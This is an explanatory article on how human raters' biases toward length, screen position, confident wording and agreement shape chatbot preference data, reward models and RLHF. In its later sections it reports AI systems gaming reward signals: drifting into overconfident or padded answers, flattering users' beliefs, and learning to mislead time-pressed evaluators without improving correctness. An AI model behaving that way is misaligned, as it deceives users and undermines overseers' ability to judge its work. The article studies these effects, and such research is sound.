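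People also differed in ways their comments didn't reveal. The average weight on length was 0.23, measured relative to the spread of each person's own ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of participants preferred shorter answers.

Choosing the longer answer can be a good judgment in one setting and a mistake in another. For a user who wants detail, a longer answer is better, and removing the "bias" would make the chatbot worse. A paid rater is meant to follow the written instructions, so if those require brevity, the rater's own preference for detail is a source of error.

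### Separating information from words

As with the egg answers, ordinary votes can't settle the dispute, so researchers need pairs in which length and content don't rise together. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of AI judges, tests them by adding filler to an answer and by cutting an answer short. Both tests would work equally well on people. A third test is to compare answers of equal length.

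| Comparison | If raters want words | If raters want information |
|---|---|---|
| An answer and the same answer with filler | The version with filler wins | They tie, or the original wins |
| A complete answer and the same answer cut short | The complete answer wins | The complete answer wins |
| Two equally long answers, one more informative | They tie | The more informative one wins |

Cutting an answer short doesn't distinguish the two tastes, but a rater who does no better than chance on it probably isn't reading.

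Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran the filler test on people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 Chatbot Arena questions in wordier form. The model then rewrote the wordy version into a plainer one, so that both had been rewritten and differed mainly in length. Three people recruited through Prolific, an online study platform, judged each pair. They could declare a tie and had to justify their choice. The researchers also tested lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness in much the same way.

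The average correlation between the five features and the human choice was −0.12, so people leaned slightly against them. Lists were a clear exception. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, and that reward models chose it as often as people did. Turning a paragraph into a list adds no facts, so people seem to like the format itself. That preference could be sensible, because a list is often easier to scan.

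However, the filler sometimes added information. In one published example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. A reader who chose the longer version might have wanted those details. The instructions also told participants to pay close attention, which may have made them rely less on length than raters working quickly would.

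Yang and colleagues instead reversed which draft was longer. For the original comparisons, they had instructed Claude to write drafts at three levels of quality, and the higher-quality draft was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Lawyers chose it 66.9% of the time, which could reflect legal skill, a preference for length, or both. So the researchers kept the better draft and had Claude rewrite the weaker one to be longer. If the better draft had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the target for the new version was 1,400, so that the weaker draft would be 400 words longer instead of 400 words shorter.

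Twelve of the original lawyers then made 300 comparisons using pairs they had judged before. They had originally chosen the better draft 70.3% of the time, but chose it only 43.7% of the time once the weaker draft was longer.

To split the original advantage into parts, Yang and colleagues assume that greater length helps a draft as much as lesser length hurts it. Call the length effect L and everything else Q, both in percentage points:

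- before the reversal, 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the reversal, 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage was therefore associated with length. If the drafts were equally long, the better one would win 57% of the time. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 points for Q.

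This is the most striking human result on length, but it doesn't prove that people prefer longer text for its own sake. Claude wrote new, longer drafts instead of padding the weaker ones with filler, so a lawyer who preferred the longer draft could have been right. Yang and colleagues note that the new drafts may have contained more useful analysis, and that in law, attention to unusual cases and fine distinctions may take more words.

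Hu and colleagues came closer to holding length constant. They asked 25 professionals and researchers with expertise in language models to compare answers to 805 questions. Answers that GPT-4 wrote when told to be concise won only 10.8% of comparisons with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words. The concise answers won 29.6% against GPT-4 answers in the same 200-word length band. Detailed answers won 61.6% against the normal answers and 56.0% against answers in their own length band.

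Much of the penalty for concise answers therefore came from comparing them with longer ones. But the concise answers had left material out, so they could have lost because people wanted the missing content. Matching lengths made little difference when the opponent was a clearly better model. Concise answers from Llama 3 70B won 5.7% of comparisons against the normal GPT-4 answers and 7.2% against similar-length ones, and those from Qwen1.5 72B did slightly worse against the similar-length answers than against the normal ones.

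### How training lengthens answers

In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labellers compared summaries, and the models trained on their choices wrote longer summaries than the reference ones. Labellers preferred longer summaries, within a limit of 24 to 48 tokens. The paper treats length as a confounder because the best length depends on how the reader weighs brevity against coverage.

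To compare models at equal length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices. It predicts the winner from which model wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When the summaries are equally long, that logarithm is 0, so the rest of the formula gives the expected win rate. In a separate comparison across a range of lengths, the model trained on human feedback beat the one trained only to imitate examples at every length, so its advantage did not come only from writing longer summaries.

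Later models had more room to lengthen their answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data. Hu and colleagues measured Tülu 2, a family of open models, before and after preference training. The largest model's average answer grew from 184 words to 267 (45%), and the two smaller models' answers grew by 39% and 44%. The developers trained these models on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated the responses. The growth is therefore not evidence about human raters, but it shows that preference training can lengthen answers substantially without human bias in the labels.

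When people do supply the labels, their choices can start the growth and training can increase it, as in the egg example, even if the reward model matches the raters' preferences perfectly. A reward model can also exaggerate a preference of the raters or learn one they don't have.

In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people and reward models judged the same rewritten pairs, so their preferences can be compared directly. People's choices had an average correlation of −0.12 with the five features, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. The reward models preferred wordier answers 60.1% of the time, often disagreeing with the human majority, but they mostly agreed with it on lists. A chatbot that learns from these models to write in lists is therefore following a preference that people share, while one that learns to pad its answers may be giving people more than they asked for.

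Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from Skywork, the reward models' training data, to find where these preferences came from. When only one of two responses contained a list, the labels favoured that response 65.5% of the time. They describe the labels as human choices, but Skywork combines human-labelled data, such as HelpSteer2, with a large amount of data that AI models generated or labelled. The reward models may have learned part of their preference from those AI labels instead of exaggerating a human one. To tell the difference, researchers would have to train a reward model on human labels alone, then test it and the same raters on pairs that differ only in length.

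## Position on the screen

Unlike length, position can't make an answer better, so researchers can measure its effect without first deciding which answer deserves to win.

### Measuring position bias

One method is to show a rater the same pair twice, once in each order. A rater who picks the same side both times has changed their mind about which answer is better.

That looks like proof of position bias, but random noise produces it too. Take a rater with β = 1, no position bias, and a true difference of 1 between the answers. This rater picks the better answer 73.1% of the time. If the two judgments are independent, the verdict changes in 2 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 39.3% of repeats. Here is the same rater with a bonus of 0.5 for whichever answer is on the left:

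| Result of the two judgments | No position bias | Left answer gains 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| Left both times | 19.7% | 30.9% |
| Right both times | 19.7% | 11.4% |

The share of changed verdicts rises only slightly, from 39.3% to 42.2%. The direction of the changes reveals the bias, as they now favour the left by almost three to one.

That ratio gives the size of the bias. If d is the quality difference and b is the position bonus, the odds of choosing the left answer are e^(d + b) in one order and e^(−d + b) in the other. Multiplying these odds gives the ratio of "left both times" to "right both times", which is e^(2b). In the table the ratio is 2.72, so b is half its logarithm, or 0.5. Because d cancels, researchers can pool easy and difficult pairs, but they need raters who judge afresh, since someone who recognises a pair may repeat the earlier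 answer.

The other method needs no repeats. The software positions the answers at random, and the researcher counts how often each position wins. Small biases take many votes to detect this way. Even without bias, the left answer's share will usually fall between 47% and 53% with 1,000 votes, and between 49% and 51% with 10,000.

Work on AI judges, such as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), uses "position consistency" for the stability of a verdict when the responses swap positions, and "preference fairness" for the lean toward one position. Studies of people often report only one of the two.

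### What people do

The evidence on human raters conflicts. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes Nvidia's dataset of the same name, shows one of the clearer biases, toward the second response. Three to five paid raters judged each pair and could not declare a tie. The researchers averaged the three closest judgments and rounded the result. The second response won 41.6% of tasks, the first won 36.5%, and the rest averaged out to no preference. Among the roughly 7,100 tasks with a winner, the second response won 53.3%, which is too far from half to be chance.

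Most of the gap came from slight preferences. Raters slightly preferred the second response in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. That gave the second response 55.6% of the slight preferences, compared with only 51.6% of the stronger ones.

But the second responses may really have been better. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of them, or that the response people read last made a stronger impression. Raters also gave each response its own helpfulness score, and the second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models in second place would explain that difference, but so would recency, because raters could see both responses when they scored them.

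The tilt almost vanished in Nvidia's next dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an average human preference of −0.003 over 40,476 pairs, on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). But the 8,857 pairs about code leaned toward the first response, with an average of −0.128, about six standard errors from zero. The other subsets leaned slightly toward the second. Here too, uneven placement of the models could be responsible.

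In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by showing each model in both positions equally often. Workers in India compared answers in ten Indian languages on their phones and could choose a tie. The researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons with the answers swapped, and on average more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same. They also found no particular bias toward either option. Even if every changed verdict had favored the same position, position would have decided fewer than 10% of the repeated comparisons.

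However, the study's design made consistency easy. Each verdict was the majority of three votes. If each rater picks the better answer 84% of the time, a single rater repeats a verdict 73% of the time, but a majority of three does so 87% of the time. Many of the comparisons were probably also lopsided, since the 30 models ranged from GPT-4o to small open models that came near the bottom in every language. The result is good evidence that position rarely overturns a clear verdict, but much weaker evidence about pairs of similar quality.

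Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran the reversal test on 75 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They chose 25 questions and 15 pairs of answers to each, and showed every pair in both orders to three workers, who had to pick a winner. On average, workers picked the same position both times in 20% of pairs. That figure counts only the position, first or second, with the larger bias, and they do not report the figure for the other.

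Koo and colleagues count the 20% as evidence that people are biased, but it can't show that without the figure for the other direction. A worker who tossed a coin would reach about 25% in each direction, and an unbiased worker who picks the better answer 72% of the time would reach about 20% in each, so the 20% could be pure noise. If the missing figure were 5%, however, the ratio would be four to one and the position bonus about 0.7.

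Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer each of 40 questions in 12 versions, some with deliberate mistakes. They then collected 5,280 comparisons from 377 crowd workers, covering every pair of answers to each question in both orders. The paper's introduction describes the crowd workers as almost unbiased about order, but its analysis contradicts this, reporting a "distinct and notable preference" for the first answer.

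They also had 20 people with master's degrees or higher judge 200 of the comparisons, and these experts leaned toward the second answer. Even with no bias, the second answer's share would vary by up to 7 points either way in 95% of samples this small, and ties make the estimate even less precise. A random 200 would also include only about four pairs in both orders, so the better answers could have appeared second more often by chance.

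People may lean toward the first answer, the second, or neither, perhaps depending on the task and interface. The measured biases are mostly small, and none of these studies establishes a general human preference for one position.

### When position should matter most

Position should matter most when the answers are nearly equal. With a position bonus of 0.5, an answer that is better by 3 wins 97.1% of the time in the favoured position and 92.4% in the other. An answer that is better by only 0.2 wins 66.8% of the time in the favoured position and 42.6% in the other, so position decides which answer people usually choose. Close pairs are common in RLHF, where both responses often come from the same model, and less common on a leaderboard that compares strong models with weak ones.

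Long answers are another likely case, because people read them one after the other. By the end of the second answer, a rater may have forgotten much of the first, or may have already settled on the first and only skimmed the second. These two effects would bias ratings in opposite directions, which might help explain why the studies disagree. In Nvidia's later dataset, the code subset had the longest answers, at about 2,100 characters on average, and its ratings leaned toward the first response. But the code answers differed from the others in much more than length, so this only hints at an effect of length. A proper test would vary both length and order.

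The interface can also make one position easier to choose. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that offers programmers two suggested pieces of code, one above the other. They press the tab key to accept the top one, and shift and tab together for the bottom one. A programmer who presses tab out of habit favours the top suggestion without having compared anything. The tool shuffles the suggestions for this reason, to remove what its developers call "top-bottom bias". (The order in which a rater meets different pairs during a session is a separate matter, tied up with fatigue.)

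### Fitting an order effect

In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley-Terry model to include order. They multiply the strength of whichever item comes first by an extra factor, γ. For two chatbots with strengths π(A) and π(B), and A on the left:

P(A over B) = γπ(A) / (γπ(A) + π(B))

If γ is 1, order has no effect. A value above 1 favours the left and a value below 1 favours the right. Taking logarithms turns this into the earlier formula with a bias term, where b = log γ and β = 1.

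Suppose raters compare three chatbots, with 90 votes for each pair in each order. The votes below are invented.

| Left | Right | Votes for the left answer | Votes the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75 | 72 |
| B | A | 46 | 45 |
| B | C | 72 | 72 |
| C | B | 43 | 45 |
| A | C | 78 | 80 |
| C | A | 30 | 30 |

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set C's strength to 1 and estimate A, B and γ. According to *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, the best fit makes the predicted number of wins equal the actual number for each chatbot and for the left position. Here A won 257 votes, B won 180 and C won 103, while the left answer won 344 of the 540. A computer starts from a guess and adjusts the three estimates until the predicted totals match these.

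They match when A has strength 4, B has strength 2 and γ is 2. For example, A on the left beats B with probability 8 / (8 + 2) = 80%, or 72 votes out of 90. Being on the left doubles a chatbot's odds, which is a position bonus of log 2, or 0.69.

Fitting the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the same votes gives strengths of about 3.5, 1.9 and 1. The ranking is the same, but the gaps between scores are about 10% smaller, because the model has to treat the effect of position as noise.

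The fit assumes that position multiplies the odds by the same factor in every pair. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) counts it as an advantage that γ doesn't depend on the items' strengths, but in practice the effect of position may depend on them. In 11,802 decisive games between chess masters, Glickman found inconclusive signs that White's advantage grows slightly as both players get stronger, after allowing for the difference between them. With enough votes, an analyst can drop the assumption by treating "A on the left" and "A on the right" as separate competitors.

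Modeling ties usually requires one more parameter. In the usual version, a tie is most likely when the two strengths are equal, and allowing ties doesn't change the odds of winning versus losing. Scale AI's leaderboard more simply counts a tie as half a win for each model. It also includes a fixed term that can account for a preference for one side of the screen, and another for whichever model the user was already talking to.

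### Random order and fixed positions

Random order protects the ranking, as in the earlier example where a position bonus cut the better response's win rate only from 73.1% to 72.0%, but each vote carries less information. Suppose one answer is better by 0.2. With a position bonus of 0.5, a developer who ignores position needs about 13% more votes than with no bonus to find the better answer with the same confidence. With a bonus of 2, the developer needs more than five times as many, because position then decides most votes. Recording each answer's position reduces the number of extra votes needed. If other comparisons have already given a good estimate of the bonus, the developer needs about 6% more votes with a bonus of 0.5 and a little over twice as many with a bonus of 2.

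The effect of position also depends on whether the software shuffles the answers for each rater or only once for each pair. With the earlier figures, a quality gap of 0.3 and a position bonus of 0.5 for the left, the better answer wins only 45% of the votes if every rater sees it on the right. Across many such pairs the errors favour no particular model, so a leaderboard's ranking still holds, but the errors remain in the individual labels used to train a reward model. Shuffling for each rater raises the better answer's share to 57%, so extra votes make the majority more likely to pick it.

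In the invented table, B won 46 of 90 votes against A when B was on the left, so a developer who always put B there might rank it above A, even though A is twice as strong.

The model can't correct for this if B was on the left in all its comparisons, because B's strength then appears in the formula only as the product γπ(B). A strength of 2 with γ = 2 gives the same product as a strength of 4 with γ = 1. The developer could estimate γ from votes between A and C in both orders. A's odds against C were 78 to 12, or 6.5, on the left and 60 to 30, or 2, on the right. The ratio of these odds is γ², so γ is about 1.8. The developer could then correct B's strength, provided that position affects B's comparisons as much as it affects A's and C's. If the new chatbot is always on the left and the old one always on the right, and there are no other comparisons, the developer can't separate the new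 chatbot's quality from the advantage of its position.

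## Confident wording

Unlike position, tone can make an answer better or worse. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Vanuatu, which is Port Vila. "Port Vila" is the best reply, and "perhaps Port Vila" is correct but less useful. "Perhaps Luganville" is wrong but gives the reader a reason to check, so it is better than "definitely Luganville". A rater who knows the capital can rank all four, but one who doesn't has to rely mostly on tone.

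### Changing the tone of a response

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes from raters. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and varied the style with instructions that raters never saw. For assertive responses, they told the model to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". For cautious ones, they asked for "a cautious, defensive and uncertain" manner. For other responses, they asked for simple or complex language, or gave no style instruction.

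For example, the researchers asked Command, a model from Cohere, how to make sloe gin. In the assertive style, it began "Sure! Here's a recipe for sloe gin" and listed ingredients and steps. In the cautious style, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. So the instruction changed the content as well as the tone, which makes the results harder to interpret.

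Three separate groups of crowd workers judged the 1,500 responses. One marked errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and the third scored assertiveness and complexity. They saw responses two at a time but scored each one separately, so these are ratings, not pairwise comparisons. Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

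| Style | Responses in which raters reported a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

These figures leave out refusals, which were much more common in the cautious style (24%, compared with 3.5% with no instruction).

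Raters thought the cautious responses had the most factual errors and the assertive ones the fewest. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious responses and about twice as many in the assertive ones. Even if every error the raters reported was real, they caught only about 57% of the errors in cautious responses, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. Complexity had little effect on how many factual errors raters reported.

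The exact sizes are uncertain because the researchers checked few responses in each style. Their percentages correspond to 14 errors in 57 assertive responses and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a gap that chance alone could produce. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased.

### How little accuracy counted

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Hosking and colleagues had one group of raters check 900 responses for ten types of error and another group score their overall quality by whatever criteria they liked. They then used a regression to estimate the drop in score associated with each type of error. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material had much smaller ones.

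Part of the reason may be that raters overlooked most of the factual errors. The regression treats a response with an unnoticed mistake as an accurate one, which makes accuracy seem to matter less than it would to someone who knew the facts. But a developer who trains on overall scores has the same problem, since raters can't penalise a mistake they haven't noticed.

Asking raters about accuracy separately didn't fully isolate it either. As an attention check, the researchers included some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters reported more factual errors in these responses, even though a statement about sloe gin, for example, is equally true whatever the prompt was. They probably formed a poor impression of the whole response and let it affect their judgment of its accuracy.

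Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but that alone doesn't show that tone raised the scores, because good responses may also sound more assertive. The style instructions provide somewhat better evidence. Responses in the assertive style scored slightly higher than those with no instruction, and cautious ones scored lowest, though the sloe gin example shows why some cautious responses deserved lower scores.

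### How people react to hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a small bias against hedging in four public preference datasets. One of the datasets is synthetic, so not every label is human. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, and plain statements did best.

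Readers seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answers to very hard questions about capital cities or look up the answers themselves. Participants saw only the opening words of each answer. They relied on plain and emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10% of the time.

A cleaner test of tone changes only a few words. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgment and asked whether it contained an error. They had planted errors in many of the explanations and randomly varied the wording, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These figures seem to include explanations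 with no planted error, because participants flagged about 58% of the flawed ones on average. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding real mistakes.

Tone had no clear effect on how much participants agreed with the AI or trusted it. A confident tone could still have raised trust slightly by making readers miss errors. Among people who read a flawed explanation, those who missed the error rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, compared with 1.99 for those who noticed it. If a confident tone made 10% of readers miss an error, average trust would rise by about 0.1, which is too little for this experiment to detect.

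Hedges can help people a lot when they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people read records of someone telling OpenAI's GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place. In the conditions below, they couldn't see which piece the model chose and had to decide from its message alone whether to accept the move.

| Message | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
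|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges where GPT-4.1 reported more uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

In the third row, the researchers knew which moves were wrong and placed the hedges accordingly. In the last row, the hedges were based on the model's reported uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its mistakes. Those hedges made participants reject many more correct moves than the description alone did, but only slightly more wrong ones. Participants took the hedges seriously whether or not they were informative.

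The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested bilingual people in English and one of three other languages, with 45 participants per language. Participants relied on emphatic answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. They also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese, whose speakers routinely hedge more.

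People don't always prefer confident wording. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether claims were true while receiving advice in eight styles. Direct, confident advice was among the best for accuracy, but participants preferred a style that offered loosely related context. The study was exploratory, with only five claims per style, and the confident advice always came from correct evidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which suitable expressions of uncertainty increased users' trust and satisfaction.

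### Why tone matters most when checking is hard

Checking a fact takes more effort than noticing a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues told raters to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, and paid them £0.60 for each pair of responses they checked for errors. Median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater had less than three minutes to read a prompt and two responses and answer 14 questions about errors, which left little time for searching.

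Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for this tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, it should have the most influence when people can't easily explain the reasons for a judgment. When they can, someone with the right answer may persuade others without sounding sure.

Mental load also affects how people judge confidence. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes an experiment with two mock witnesses, who each made one true and one false statement. One sounded confident both times, while the other sounded confident only when she was right. Adults later believed the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy, but adults under extra mental load believed the one who always sounded confident.

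To include this in the model, let k be the share of the quality difference that a rater can perceive, from 0 to 1. Let d be the full difference and t the advantage of confident wording. If the correct answer hedges and the wrong one sounds sure, then with β = 1:

P(correct answer wins) = sigmoid(k × d − t)

Suppose d is 4 and t is 1.

| Question | k | Correct answer wins, same tone | Correct answer wins, hedged against confident |
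|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for this rater | 1 | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 0.1 | 59.9% | 35.4% |

The effect of wording is 1 in every row. It lowers the share of raters who choose the correct answer by about 3 percentage points on the easy question but by 24 on the hard one, where most raters now choose the wrong answer. A majority chooses the wrong answer whenever k is below t/d, which is one quarter here.

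A lower β can't produce this reversal, because it shrinks the effects of quality and tone by the same factor. A rater who doesn't know the subject notices less of the quality but just as much of the tone. With β = 0.1 and k = 1, the correct answer still wins sigmoid(0.1 × 3) = 57.4% of the time.

Some of the evidence fits this account. Park and colleagues found that tone had the strongest effect on explanations that left out a step. Those errors were also the hardest to notice. Participants flagged 39% of them, compared with 69% of contradictions. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose questions their participants were unlikely to know the answers to, so their results probably show the effect of wording at its strongest.

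There is less evidence on expertise itself. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to a conflicting AI answer, with each extra point of confidence cutting the odds by about 42%. But confident people aren't always experts. The researchers who checked facts for Hosking and colleagues differed from the crowd workers in both knowledge and care, so comparing the groups can't separate the effects of the two. A direct test would show experts and novices the same pairs, with the tones swapped for half of each group.

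### When confidence is a fair sign of accuracy

Relying on confidence can be sensible. Someone who says "I'm sure the shop is open" is usually more likely to be right than someone who says "it might be", so a rater who can't check an answer has good reason to consider how confidently it is worded.

Confidence is useful evidence when a writer's confident answers are right more often than its hesitant ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people, most of them without expertise in the subjects, to read AI explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants tended to overestimate accuracy when the models used their default wording. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates improved and they got better at telling right answers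 from wrong ones.

The writer also needs a reason to be honest about its confidence. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* concludes that trusting confident people may be justified when they share your goals, but that it also leaves you vulnerable to people who fake confidence.

Language models often fail to match their wording to their accuracy. Rathi and colleagues prompted models to express their certainty. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded emphatic, and two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate in every tone. GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong 15% of the time, and the smaller Llama model's were wrong 49% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most leading models, including GPT-5, still matched their wording to their accuracy poorly unless researchers prompted them carefully. Models also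 hedge less than people. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), human advisers used hedging terms about 40% more often than AI advisers.

A pairwise comparison adds another difficulty, because both answers respond to the same question. Suppose a model usually sounds confident on questions it knows and hesitant on others. A user who asks it many questions can learn from its tone which answers to trust. But when a rater compares two of its answers to one question, the difference in tone may come only from randomness in the model's word choice, in which case it doesn't help the rater choose between them.

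### How training breaks the link

Even if confidence is a good sign of accuracy at first, training on raters' choices can make it useless. For example, a model might get half of a set of hard questions right and always give the same answer to each, so that training can change only its wording. Before training, it sounds confident on 80% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. A confident answer is therefore right 73% of the time and a hedged one only 22%, so raters who can't check the answers have a good reason to prefer confident ones.

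Suppose the reward model learns from human comparisons to add 1 to the score of any confident answer. The best policy then multiplies the odds of confident wording by e^(1/η), whether the answer is right or wrong.

| | Before training | η = 0.5 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds confident when right | 80% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Sounds confident when wrong | 30% | 76% | nearly 100% |
| Confident answers that are right | 73% | 56% | 50% |

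The model's knowledge has not increased, but it has almost stopped hedging. At the lower penalty weight, a confident answer is no more likely to be right than any other.

Real models have changed in this direction. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 and Llama 2 models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases before RLHF, and did the reverse afterward. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which ordinary RLHF generally made models more accurate but made their stated confidence a worse guide to whether they were right.

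Reward models may cause much of this. Leng and colleagues attached high and low confidence scores to identical responses, and the reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the versions with high confidence scores, even when the response was bad. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. As with length, reward models may favor confident wording more strongly than human raters do.

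Zhou and colleagues found signs of this. A reward model trained on their four datasets gave plain openings an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means plain wording wins 99.7% of the time, but hedged texts were at only a slight disadvantage in the datasets. The comparison is rough, because the researchers scored opening phrases with no answer attached.

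Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Among responses that raters scored equally for quality, those from Meta's Llama 2 sounded more assertive than those from Cohere's Command. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without RLHF. But the models differed in many other ways, so a better test would start with two copies of the same model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF. They found that evaluators working under time limits approved more answers afterward, although correctness barely improved.

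People may keep trusting a confident tone after it stops being informative. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had an AI give five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 of 50 rounds. Participants learned after each round whether they had chosen well. In the remaining rounds, the AI's tone matched its accuracy perfectly, but participants still made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with an average of 97% for people whose AI had been reliable from the start.

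Raters often don't get even that feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted to an assistant's reliability when they learned the correct answers. Without those answers, they relied on helpful and unhelpful assistants about equally by the end.

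## Agreement and flattery

Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the user's beliefs as well as the text, while a researcher can measure length or tone from the text alone. "Muscle doesn't turn into fat" corrects one user and confirms what another already thought, so a rater who favours agreement may reward opposite answers when different users ask the same question.

Sycophancy means telling users what they believe or want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count, so anyone measuring sycophancy has to judge whether the user is right.

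### Agreement in human preference data

The founding study is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH dataset, in which crowd workers had chosen the better of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic, or closer to the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Each feature was scored +1, −1 or 0 for a tie. A logistic regression then gave every feature a weight and predicted the human choice:

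P(A over B) = sigmoid(sum of weight × feature)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score difference calculated from named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A response with that advantage over an otherwise equal rival would win 56% of the time, which corresponds to a bias term of 0.24. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

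The effect isn't all sycophancy, because the feature covers preferences as well as beliefs. If a user mentions being vegetarian, a recipe without meat matches the user's preferences and should be preferred. The regression also relies on GPT-4's judgments of which response is more truthful. If GPT-4 missed an error that pleased the user, the regression would treat the two responses as equally truthful.

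In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to separate appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets of human choices. The grader assessed whether the user's claims were valid and rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

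| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The corresponding bias terms are about 0.36 and 0.10. Unlike the regression, these counts don't hold other qualities of the responses constant.

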